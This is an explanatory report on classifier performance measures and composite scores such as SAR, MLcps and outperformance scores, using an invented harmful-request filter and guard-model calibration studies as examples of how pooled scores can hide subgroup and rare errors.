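# Combining classifier performance measures into one score, and the subgroup and rare errors such scores can hide

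## What do the common measures of a classifier tell you?

A classifier is a system that assigns each item it receives to a class. A spam filter sorts e-mail, a diagnostic model sorts tumours into malignant and benign, and a safety filter sorts requests to a chatbot into harmful and harmless. These are binary classifiers, which separate a positive class, the thing someone is looking for, from a negative class, which is everything else. A harmful request is therefore a positive for the safety filter, even though "positive" usually suggests something good.

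Evaluators test a classifier by running it on a test set, a collection of items whose true classes they know, and comparing its output with the truth. They can summarize that comparison with many different measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 measures for medical models with a yes-or-no outcome, and the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), also covers 32. People who must choose between two classifiers, or approve one for use, often want fewer numbers, so they compute a composite score, which combines two or more performance measures into one number. What they gain and lose by combining the measures depends on what each one means.

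### Scores, thresholds and four counts

Most classifiers first give each item a score, which is higher the more the item looks like a positive. Someone then picks a threshold, and the classifier labels every item above it positive. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats the threshold as a setting that the user can adjust to trade false positives against false negatives.

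According to OpenAI's documentation page *Moderation*, the company's moderation model returns both a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each of thirteen categories of content. In the page's example, a frame from a war film gets 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI warns customers who build their own rules on the scores that they may have to recalibrate those rules when it upgrades the model, so a threshold that suits one version may not suit the next.

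With the threshold fixed, every test item lands in one of four cells. A true positive (TP) is a positive that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a positive that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a negative that it wrongly flags, and a true negative (TN) is a negative that it correctly lets pass. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Here it is for filter A, an invented classifier for harmful requests, after a test on 10,000 requests of which 1,000 are harmful:

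| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by filter A | 936 (TP) | 180 (FP) | 1,116 |
| Passed by filter A | 64 (FN) | 8,820 (TN) | 8,884 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

### Measures of decisions at a threshold

Classifier measures fall into three families: those that use only the classifier's decisions, those that use the order of its scores, and those that treat the scores as probabilities. *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009) sorted 18 measures this way, and *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* (Berrar, 2024) uses the same division. Measures in the first family need only the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

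| Measure | Formula | Filter A |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence: share of all items that are truly positive | (TP + FN) / all items | 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy: share of all items classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all items | 9,756 / 10,000 = 0.976 |
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate): share of true positives caught | TP / (TP + FN) | 936 / 1,000 = 0.936 |
| Specificity: share of true negatives let through | TN / (TN + FP) | 8,820 / 9,000 = 0.98 |
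| False-positive rate: share of true negatives wrongly flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 180 / 9,000 = 0.02 |
| Precision: share of flagged items that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 936 / 1,116 = 0.839 |

Prevalence describes the test set, not the filter, but some of the other measures, most clearly accuracy, are hard to interpret without it. A filter that flagged nothing would get 9,000 of these 10,000 requests right, an accuracy of 0.90, so filter A's 0.976 should be compared with 0.90 rather than with zero. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the more unbalanced the classes are, the easier it is to reach a high accuracy by putting everything in the larger one. Accuracy also counts a missed harmful request and a blocked harmless one as equally bad.

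Recall and precision share a numerator, and people new to the subject often confuse them. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and the flag is all anyone has to go on when the filter is in use. A moderator who reads filter A's flagged requests will find that about 84 in every 100 are harmful.

Precision also changes with prevalence. Suppose filter A keeps its recall of 0.936 and its false-positive rate of 0.02, but only 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. It now catches about 94 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so precision drops to about 0.32, while accuracy rises slightly to 0.980. Prevalence alone does not change recall or specificity, because each is a proportion within one true class. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, call such measures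 skew-invariant, provided that the mix of items inside each class stays the same. If the remaining harmful requests are harder to spot, recall will fall too.

The F1 score and the Matthews correlation coefficient, two popular measures that combine the four counts, also belong to the decision family. Every measure in this family describes a classifier and a threshold together. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate can each only rise or stay the same.

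### Measures of ranking

An evaluator who may not yet know which threshold a classifier will use may want to know how well its scores separate positives from negatives regardless of threshold. Medical statisticians call this property discrimination, and the term has that meaning in this report. Prati and Johari use the same word for measures at a threshold, so readers need to check its meaning in each paper.

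The usual measure of it is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. ("Receiver operating characteristic" is a name left over from wartime work on radar receivers.) To draw the curve, one slides the threshold from the highest score to the lowest and plots recall against the false-positive rate at each step. The area underneath has a simple reading: it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Random scores give an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. To compute it, one compares every positive with every negative:

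AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

Suppose a classifier gives three positives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three negatives scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine pairs of one positive and one negative. The positives at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three negatives, which gives six pairs in the right order. The positive at 0.4 scores higher than the negatives at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.7, which adds two. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.889.

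Calculating the area under the curve gives the same figure. As the threshold drops below 0.9 and then 0.8, recall rises to 2/3 with no false positives. Below 0.7, the false-positive rate rises to 1/3, and below 0.4, recall reaches 1 and stays there. The area is therefore a rectangle of width 1/3 and height 2/3 plus a rectangle of width 2/3 and height 1, which total 8/9.

The AUC is 0.889 whatever threshold is chosen, but the classifier's decisions depend on the threshold. At 0.5, the classifier catches two of the three positives and wrongly flags one negative, for an accuracy of 4/6. At 0.35, it catches all three positives and still wrongly flags one negative, for an accuracy of 5/6. At 0.75, accuracy is also 5/6, but the one error is a missed positive.

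The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives a short proof. A strictly increasing transformation leaves every pairwise comparison between scores unchanged, so the AUC, which is the average of those comparisons, is unchanged too. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted probability of cancer by 100, which makes a woman at extreme risk appear safe but does not change the AUC.

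### Measures of predicted probabilities

Measures in the third family assess the score as a forecast of probability. A score of 0.8 means the classifier puts the chance that a request is harmful at 80 per cent. Calibration is the agreement between these predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the requests with scores near 0.8 are harmful.

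Checking this takes groups of items, since a single request is either harmful or it is not. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share of positives, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |observed share of positives − average predicted probability|

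Researchers who study safety filters often use a variant that bins items by the model's confidence in its chosen class and compares that confidence with the share of correct answers. The result of either version depends on the choice of bins. If there are too few, errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, and if there are too many, each bin holds too few items to give a reliable frequency. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of predicted against observed frequencies because it also shows where the model's predictions are too high or too low.

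Two further measures score each forecast directly against the outcome. Write y = 1 for a positive, y = 0 for a negative and p for the predicted probability of a positive. Then, averaging over all items:

Brier score = average of (y − p)²

Log loss = average of −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both. For the six items above, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36 for the positives and 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01 for the negatives. They add up to 1.00, so the Brier score is 0.167. The log loss is 0.485 with natural logarithms and 0.700 with the base-2 logarithms that Berrar uses. Log losses are therefore comparable only when they use the same base. Dividing all six scores by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.889 but raises the Brier score to 0.493.

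The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. A positive case with a predicted probability of 0.01 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum, and one with a probability of 0.0001 adds hardly more, because a squared error cannot exceed 1. Log loss has no upper limit, and the same two cases have log losses of 4.6 and 9.2.

Both measures are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probability. To prove this for the Brier score, let p be the true probability and q the reported one. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is lowest at q = p and rises if the forecaster exaggerates or is too cautious.

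The Brier score already mixes two properties, calibration and resolution, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean good calibration. A standard decomposition, which Prati and Johari restate, splits the score into uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who predicts the prevalence for every item. Resolution is the credit for sorting items into groups with different observed frequencies. Reliability, despite its name, is the penalty for miscalibration.

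### How the families come apart

Suppose a filter gives a score of 0.4 to each of 50 harmful requests and 0.2 to each of 50 harmless ones. Every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags nothing, so its recall is 0 and its accuracy is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, it makes no errors.

The better threshold does not improve the probabilities. All the requests with a score of 0.4 are harmful, and none of those with a score of 0.2 are. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.20, all of which comes from miscalibration. A filter that gives all 100 requests a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are harmful, but it cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.25.

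Measures also conflict for real models, though less sharply. Van Calster and colleagues analysed a test on 894 women of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91, but the data contained 23 per cent more malignant tumours than its probabilities predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities with a formula that preserves their order, the Brier score and log loss improved. At the 10 per cent threshold that doctors often use, recall also rose, but specificity and accuracy fell because the higher probabilities put more women above the threshold.

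Filters for AI systems have the same problem. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is safe. On a set of prompts written to get past safeguards, the WildGuard model had an F1 score of 92.8 per cent but a calibration error of 34.9 per cent. Two years later, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) reported smaller calibration errors in *Safety Reconstructed*, 13.8 per cent for Qwen3Guard and 8.75 per cent for their own LLaDA-Guard.

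Order-preserving corrections can fix much of a filter's poor calibration, so poor calibration need not rule the filter out. But these corrections cannot separate cases that the filter has given the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict and gives 99.8 per cent of cases a score of zero or one. Moving the threshold between those two values barely changes the guard's decisions.

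Published evaluations mostly use measures from the first two families. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences outside health care, where more than half the papers used it, and AUC was the most common at the medical conference. The Brier score and log loss were rare. The shares are approximate because the reading was automated, but the imbalance is large enough to remain even if the model misread some papers.

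### Subgroups and tail errors

All the figures for filter A are pooled measures, which means they are calculated over the whole test set. A subgroup is a part of the test population that shares some feature, such as requests in one language or requests about one kind of harm. That feature may or may not be labelled in the test set. The confusion matrix would be the same whether filter A's 64 misses were spread over every kind of harmful request or mostly fell in a single kind.

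A tail error is an error that involves a rare input, appears only when the operator requires a very low false-positive rate, or is unusually severe. Recall doesn't account for severity, so it falls by 0.001 whether filter A misses a request for a cruel joke or a request for help with a poison.

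## How do fixed formulas combine several measures into one score?

Someone who trains forty versions of a filter and can deploy only one has to rank them, and the measures described above may each produce a different ranking. A program that automatically tries hundreds of settings and keeps the best also needs a rule for comparing them. *Model evaluation*, a page from the guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, shows a user naming one scoring measure from a fixed list before starting cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different parts of the data).

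*MLcps* (Akshay, Abedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest argument for a composite score. They observe that the best model rarely has the highest value on every measure. Comparing many measures for many models takes time and lets the user's preferences influence the result. Some methods also accept only one measure. For example, wrapper feature selection, which biologists use to pick important genes, trains a model on many subsets of the input variables and keeps the subset with the best score, so the chosen genes may suit only that measure.

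Fixing a formula in advance stops an evaluator from looking at the results and then promoting whichever measure favours a preferred model. But someone still has to choose the formula, and that choice matters whenever the measures disagree. In the sample data in PyPI's *MLcps*, the software's download page, a nearest-neighbour model has lower values than two support vector machines on all six measures listed, so any sensible formula ranks it last. The two support vector machines have the same accuracy, 0.888, but one has a recall of 0.977 and a precision of 0.86, and the other has a recall of 0.920 and a precision of 0.90. A formula that ranks these two has to set how much recall counts relative to precision, even if its user doesn't know what that trade-off is.

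### Formulas built from the confusion matrix

The most familiar composites can be calculated from the four counts alone. The table gives their values for filter A on its original test, where 10 per cent of requests were harmful, and for a second case with the same recall and false-positive rate, where only 1 per cent are harmful.

| Score | Formula | Filter A, prevalence 0.10 | Filter A, prevalence 0.01 |
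|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Geometric mean | √(recall × specificity) | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.885 | 0.478 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.873 | 0.542 |

Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, so the two true classes have equal weight however many items each contains. A filter that flags nothing has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, whereas its plain accuracy on filter A's test set was 0.90. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the same two rates, which is 0 for that filter.

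F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so true negatives don't affect it. If evaluators added 90,000 harmless requests to the test and filter A correctly passed them all, its F1 would still be 0.885. The score also depends on which class evaluators call positive. With "harmless" as the positive class, filter A's original confusion matrix gives an F1 of 0.986.

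The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts and does not change when the classes swap names. It runs from −1 to 1, and a classifier that guesses at random has an expected value of 0. An equivalent form makes it easier to interpret:

Matthews² = (recall + specificity − 1) × (precision + share of passed items that are truly negative − 1)

For filter A the two brackets are 0.916 and 0.832, and the square root of their product, the Matthews coefficient, is 0.873. The left bracket contains rates within each true class, and the right one contains rates within each decision. A classifier better than chance needs both brackets to be high for a high coefficient. At a prevalence of 0.01, filter A's precision falls to 0.32, which lowers the right bracket.

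Filter A looks very different under balanced accuracy and F1 at that lower prevalence, though both scores are correct. Balanced accuracy stays the same because recall and specificity are unchanged, while F1 falls because precision drops.

In *BenchMetrics*, Canbek, Taskaya Temizel and Sagiroglu tried to settle which of these formulas is best. They calculated 13 established measures and two newer ones for every possible confusion matrix of a given size, of which there are 286 for ten test items and 2,667,126 for 250. They then rated the measures on 18 criteria, such as whether a measure changes smoothly and how much it depends on class imbalance. Matthews came first and balanced accuracy second. This is a good reason to prefer Matthews as a general summary when nothing is known about the application, but it can't show that Matthews suits a given application. The ranking is also a composite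 itself, because the researchers aggregated the results on their criteria to produce it.

### How much can one measure compensate for another?

In a composite score, compensation means that a high value on one measure can offset a low value on another. Some kinds of average allow more compensation than others. The table applies four kinds of average to recall and specificity. Its last column gives the lowest recall at which a filter with perfect specificity can still score 0.80.

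| Combination | Recall 0.5, specificity 1 | Recall 0.1, specificity 1 | Lowest recall for a score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With the arithmetic mean, a gain of one point in specificity always makes up for a loss of one point in recall, no matter how low recall already is. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so if recall halves, specificity must double to keep the score the same, which is impossible if specificity is already above 0.5. The harmonic mean allows even less compensation, and the minimum allows none.

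The means differ much less among good classifiers. Filter A's recall of 0.936 and specificity of 0.98 have an arithmetic mean of 0.9580, a geometric mean of 0.9577 and a harmonic mean of 0.9575. To score 0.95 with perfect specificity, a filter needs a recall of 0.90 under the arithmetic mean and 0.9025 under the geometric mean. The geometric mean therefore guards against classifiers that fail outright on one measure, but it does little to reveal a recall that is too low for the job.

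The more measures a mean includes, the more easily high values offset a low one. If a filter has a recall of 0.5 and perfect values on nine other measures, the arithmetic mean is 0.95 and the geometric mean is 0.93, while the minimum is still 0.5. But the minimum depends only on the lowest value, so two filters with a recall of 0.90 tie even if one has a specificity of 0.91 and the other 0.99. Using the minimum also assumes that 0.90 on one measure is as good as 0.90 on another, which is doubtful for measures as different as recall and AUC.

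### SAR: one measure from each family

The formulas so far all belong to the decision family, so they cannot detect a badly calibrated classifier whose decisions at the chosen threshold happen to be good. In 2004 Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed a composite, SAR, that draws on all three families:

SAR = [accuracy + AUC + (1 − root mean squared error)] / 3

The root mean squared error is the square root of the Brier score. According to *A Visualization-Based Exploratory Technique for Classifier Comparison with Respect to Multiple Metrics*, by Alaiz-Rodríguez, Japkowicz and Tischer, the two researchers sorted performance measures into three groups, mapped how the groups relate, and then designed SAR to combine the properties of all three.

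In the six-item example from the previous section, the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.667, the AUC was 0.889 and the Brier score was 0.167, which gives a SAR of 0.716. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.889 but lowers SAR to 0.562, because the probabilities are now far too low and none reaches the threshold. SAR therefore reflects a fault that doesn't affect AUC. But someone who sees only the 0.562 can't tell whether the ranking, the threshold or the calibration is at fault, and each needs a different repair.

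Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this kind of averaging four years later. They ran nine standard classifiers on 15 public data sets, calculated the three components for each and averaged everything into one figure per classifier. They reported this figure as 1 − SAR, the distance from a perfect score, so lower is better. C4.5, a decision-tree method, got 0.237 and a support vector machine got 0.242, which suggests that the two are nearly interchangeable.

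The detailed results show that C4.5 and the support vector machine failed on different data sets. On the Sick data set, the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.50, no better than random, while C4.5 had 0.95. On the Labor data set, C4.5 misclassified 26 per cent of cases and the support vector machine 10 per cent. Averaging hid these differences because each method's failures offset the other's. The researchers concluded that combining measures with equal weights "may be dangerous" and recommended selecting the information relevant to the purpose. They also plotted the classifiers on a two-dimensional map that preserved the distances between their 45 results as far as possible. C4.5 and the support vector machine lay about equally far from an ideal classifier but well apart from each other, a difference that a single score cannot show because it measures only the distance to the ideal.

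### MLcps: the area of a polygon

SAR has three fixed components. MLcps, the "machine learning cumulative performance score", accepts any set of measures on a common scale. Akshay and colleagues draw each measure as a ray from a central point, with its length equal to the measure's value and equal angles between the rays. Joining the tips gives a polygon, as in a radar chart, and the score is its area. With n measures, the angle between neighbouring rays is 2π/n. Two neighbours of lengths d(i) and d(i+1) enclose a triangle with an area of ½ × d(i) × d(i+1) × sin(2π/n), and adding the triangles gives

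MLcps = ½ × sin(2π/n) × Σ d(i) × d(i+1)

where the last ray counts as a neighbour of the first.

The score is on a different scale from the measures that go into it. A model with perfect values gets 1.30 with three measures, 2 with four and 2.60 with six, so scores built from different numbers of measures are not comparable. The score is an area, so it changes with the square of the measures, and a 10 per cent drop in every measure lowers it by 19 per cent. The sample data on PyPI includes two support vector machines. With the six measures in the order listed, the one with higher recall scores 2.002 and the one with higher precision scores 1.995.

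The researchers tried MLcps on five data sets. They trained eight kinds of model on each of the first four and six kinds on the last.

| Data set | Task | Items | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | Tell male from female patients by gene activity | 136 | 82 and 54 |
| Cervical cancer | Tell tumour from normal tissue | 58 | 29 and 29 |
| Breast cancer, microRNA | Tell tumour from normal tissue | 1,207 | about 91% tumours |
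| Breast cancer, messenger RNA | Tell tumour from normal tissue | 1,219 | about 91% tumours |
| Body signals | Tell drinkers from non-drinkers by health readings | 100,000 | almost equal |

The breast cancer data show why it helps to use several measures. Every model had a precision above 90 per cent, and if the researchers had used precision alone, they would have chosen a "dummy", a baseline that learns nothing from the inputs. About nine samples in ten are tumours, so calling every sample a tumour gives a precision of about 91 per cent.

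To support the polygon itself, Akshay and colleagues argue that a robust model should do well on all measures, so its values should have a small spread. They found that the model with the highest MLcps tended to have the lowest standard deviation across measures. However, in the leukaemia data, a dummy model had a smaller spread than a model that beat it on MLcps, and in the cervical cancer data, a linear model had a smaller spread than three models that beat it. They explain that these low-spread models did poorly on every measure. That is sensible, but it also means that low spread is not in itself a sign of quality.

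The link between a high MLcps and a low spread is also partly a product of the arithmetic. Averaged over all possible orders of the rays, the area equals

(n/2) × sin(2π/n) × [m² − v/(n − 1)]

where m is the mean of the n measures and v their variance, the square of the standard deviation. A larger spread lowers the score by construction. The effect is small when there are many measures: with seven of them, a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the bracket is 0.81 − 0.0017. Apart from the order of the rays, MLcps then ranks models almost exactly as their plain average would. High averages tend to go with low spread anyway, because values that cannot exceed 1 have little room to scatter when their mean is close to 1. The correlation would probably have appeared for many composites and doesn't single this one out.

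The researchers also checked MLcps on held-out data, setting aside 30 per cent of the items in the two breast cancer sets and the body-signals set. In all three, the model with the highest MLcps in training was also the best on the held-out items. Choosing the model with the lowest spread did worse, because it would have picked logistic regression, which was not among the top two on the test, for the messenger RNA data and a bagging classifier, which came fourth, for the body signals.

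But the researchers also used MLcps to rank the models on the test data. The check therefore shows that the ranking is stable from one sample to another, which a useful score needs, but not that the top model is the one a doctor or a laboratory should want. To show that, they would have needed an outside standard, such as the harm done by each model's errors. Comparing MLcps with a plain average of the same measures would also have been a stronger test than comparing it with lowest spread.

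In their abstract, Akshay and colleagues say that users no longer need to examine the measures individually. Their conclusion is more cautious and fits their evidence better. There they say that the score is only as reliable as the measures that go into it, that one heavily weighted measure can dominate the others, and that stakeholders may disagree about the weights. They also "strongly discourage" using MLcps without considering the context.

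### The order of the rays changes the score

MLcps has a further defect that better measures or weights would not cure. The formula multiplies each measure by its neighbours, so the area depends on the order in which someone happens to arrange the rays. Suppose a model has values of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on four measures. The sine of a right angle is 1, so in that order the area is

½ × (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.125

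If the rays alternate as 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, every product of neighboring rays is 0.5 and the area is 1.0. A model with 0.73 on all four measures has an area of 1.066 in any order. The uneven model therefore scores lower than the even one in this arrangement but higher in the other, so the ranking depends on the order of the rays.

The order of the measures around the polygon affects its area, because raising one measure by a small amount h enlarges the area by ½ × sin(2π/n) × h × (the sum of its two neighbours). An improvement in recall therefore counts for more if recall sits between two high measures than if it sits between two low ones. Seven measures, the number in the researchers' pipeline, can form 360 different polygons. Anyone free to choose among them can influence the score, which a fixed formula was supposed to prevent.

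Weights don't help, because MLcps applies them by stretching the rays, and a longer ray also makes its neighbours more influential. A weight of zero is meant to exclude a measure, but it can also reduce what the neighbouring measures contribute. For example, four perfect measures give an area of 2. If one of them gets a weight of zero and its ray stays in the chart with no length, both triangles that touch it vanish and the area falls to 1. A chart drawn with only the other three measures would have an area of 1.30.

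Critics of radar charts in other fields had already found the problem. Feldman warned in *Social Indicators Research* that filled radar charts are unsuitable for comparing performance, because moving the measures to different axes can reverse a ranking or change whether the same thing appears to improve or decline over time. *More Issues with the Use of Radar Plots for Constructing Composite Indicators* (2026) responds to a recent article in the same journal that still built an indicator from a polygon's area. It argues that the article's author knew of the limitations but underestimated how serious they are.

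One response is to choose the order of the rays by rule. Dorador (2025), in *Optimizing Feature Ordering in Radar Charts for Multi-Profile Comparison*, searches all possible orders for the one with the smallest jumps between neighbouring rays. This makes the charts easier to read and the choice of order reproducible. But the best order depends on which models are being compared, so if a score used this order, adding a third model could change the ranking of the first two.

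Dorador also describes the origami plot, a redesigned radar chart whose area does not depend on the order of the measures. One construction with this property inserts an extra ray of fixed length c halfway between each pair of neighbouring measures. In the area formula, each measure is then multiplied by c instead of by its neighbours, and the area becomes c × sin(π/n) × Σ d(i), which is the arithmetic mean times a constant. This area therefore ranks models exactly as a plain average does, and high values on some measures can offset low values on others to the same extent.

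### Putting measures on a common scale

Averaging measures also assumes that their values mean comparable things. An F1 of 0.6 is worse than useless on a balanced test set, where a classifier that flags everything gets 0.667, but respectable at a prevalence of 0.1, where flagging everything gets only 0.18. Zhao, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Outperformance Score*, take this example as their starting point. They replace the raw value of a measure with its percentile in a reference distribution of possible classifiers:

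Outperformance score = probability that a reference classifier has a lower value, given the same prevalence

For measures at a single threshold, the reference distribution treats every combination of false-positive rate and miss rate (1 − recall) as equally likely. In a square with these two rates as axes, each point represents a possible classifier. The outperformance score is the share of the square's area occupied by classifiers that do worse.

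When F1 is at least as high as flagging everything would give, the classifiers that do better occupy a triangle in the corner where both error rates are low. With π for prevalence, the researchers' formula then simplifies to

Outperformance score = 1 − 2π(1 − F1)² / [(1 − π) × F1 × (2 − F1)]

For filter A, the triangle has sides of 0.029 and 0.207 and an area of 0.003, which gives an outperformance score of 0.997, compared with an F1 of 0.885. When prevalence drops to 0.01, F1 falls to 0.478, but the outperformance score falls only to 0.992. The outperformance score describes the filter better here because the filter's error rates are the same in both cases.

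Zhao and colleagues applied the method to real heart disease data. They trained one model and tested it on a general sample, people over 70 and a simulated hospital population.

| Test set | Prevalence | F1 | Outperformance score of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.091 | 0.408 | 0.892 |
| Over 70 | 0.19 | 0.453 | 0.799 |
| Hospital | 0.30 | 0.614 | 0.850 |

The model appears weakest on the general sample when measured by F1, but it is weakest on the elderly sample when measured by outperformance score. The researchers expected the latter result because age is a strong predictor of heart disease and is less informative when everyone is old. The method also resolved a conflict between precision and lift, which is precision divided by prevalence. Among the 500 people the model ranked highest, precision was best in the hospital set and lift was best in the general set. The two measures have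 the same outperformance score because they differ only by a constant factor when prevalence is fixed.

The common scale squeezes good classifiers together near the top. Half of the square belongs to classifiers that do worse than random guessing, which nobody would deploy, so almost any serious classifier gets a high percentile. At a prevalence of 0.1, F1 values of 0.80 and 0.885 become 0.991 and 0.997. A score of 0.99 means that a classifier beats 99 per cent of this imaginary pool, not of the products someone might buy instead. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other reference distributions are possible, and a different one would give different percentiles.

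Standardizing the measures does not make them agree either. On the heart data, the outperformance score of F1 is higher for the general sample than for the hospital set (0.892 against 0.850), but the standardized area under the precision-recall curve is higher for the hospital set (0.909 against 0.869). Anyone combining the two measures into one number still has to decide how much each should count. The researchers leave to future work whether outperformance scores are best combined by a plain or a weighted average. None of the formulas in this section comes with a reason for its weights. That reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as the pattern of the data or how serious each kind of error is.

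## Can principal component analysis produce a single validation score?

Principal component analysis (PCA) calculates weights from the data. Given a table of models and their performance measures, it finds the weighted sum of the measures that varies most across models. Pearson introduced the method in 1901 and Hotelling developed it independently in 1933, according to *Chapter 5 Principal Component Analysis*, part of an online guide to composite indicators. People who build economic and social indices often use PCA to set weights. The usual reason, according to *Chapter 6 Weights*, is that calculated weights carry less risk of subjective bias than weights chosen by experts.

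A score built with principal component analysis would have a justification for its weights, which the SAR and MLcps formulas lack. But one weighted sum can replace several measures only if they mostly rise and fall together.

### Do the measures vary together?

Ferri and colleagues tested this in 2009 with 18 measures. They trained six kinds of model on 30 data sets and ran five-fold cross-validation 20 times for each, which gave 600 results per data set and 18,000 in total. They calculated the correlations separately for each data set and then averaged the 30 tables, because differences between data sets would otherwise have outweighed differences between models. The table shows some of the rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order.

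| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | Rank correlation with AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| F-measure, averaged over classes | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Brier score (reversed) | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 1 |
| Calibration error, by bins (reversed) | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Log loss (reversed) | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Kappa is accuracy rescaled so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranks models almost exactly as accuracy does. The AUC is much more distinct. None of the four versions in the study had a correlation above 0.82 with any measure outside the AUC family. Even with a fairly loose criterion, grouping the measures by similarity produced four clusters. One contained the AUC versions and log loss, another contained the decision measures and most of the probability measures, and the other two each contained a single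 calibration measure.

These results are old, and the data sets had between 80 and 5,000 items, so the exact figures may not hold for a large modern filter. The log loss figures also depend on how the researchers handled probabilities near zero. Log loss has no upper limit, so they replaced any probability below 0.00001 with 0.00001. They suspected that earlier studies had found log loss much closer to the Brier score because those studies handled such probabilities differently.

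Two measures can rank models differently even when their correlation is 0.95. If the measures follow a joint normal distribution across models, with correlation r, they rank a random pair of models in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π. That is 6 per cent of pairs at a correlation of 0.98, 10 per cent at 0.95 and 25 per cent at 0.70. Ferri and colleagues add that competing methods usually perform about equally well, so a conclusion reached with one measure may not hold under another.

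They also showed that the type of noise affects which measures are most reliable. In 10,000 simulated comparisons at each noise level, they counted how often each measure ranked the worse of two classifiers above the better one. With random errors in the true labels, accuracy and related measures were wrong slightly less often than the rest, averaging about 29 per cent against 31 per cent for most other measures. With random noise in the predicted probabilities, AUC and the Brier score were wrong about 9 per cent of the time and accuracy about 18 per cent.

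The measures agreed much less on imbalanced data. Accuracy, kappa and balanced accuracy were practically interchangeable on the balanced data sets but not on the imbalanced ones. Seliya, Khoshgoftaar and Van Hulse (2009) applied factor analysis, a method related to PCA, to results from 35 imbalanced data sets, and the measures fell into two to four groups. Bruhns's 2008 thesis, *An Empirical Study of Performance Metrics for Classifier Evaluation in Machine Learning*, also used factor analysis to study how measures relate. It introduced a "relative performance" metric to simplify comparing several classifiers, and used it to check whether the default settings of a popular data-mining program were reasonable.

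Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) repeated this comparison in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*. They calculated four measures (AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and the Matthews coefficient) across the whole range of possible recalls and specificities, using the class proportions of real test sets. All four measures were closely related when anomalies made up 10 to 28 per cent of the items. They diverged when the proportion was below 6 per cent, with F1 and AUC agreeing least.

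Hermary and colleagues did not train any models for this analysis. Their range includes many classifiers worse than guessing, and because each point has only one pair of rates, AUC behaves like balanced accuracy. Their correlations therefore don't estimate what an evaluator would find among forty real filters. But they show the same trend as the 2009 results from trained models, in which a single measure represented the others less well as positives became rarer.

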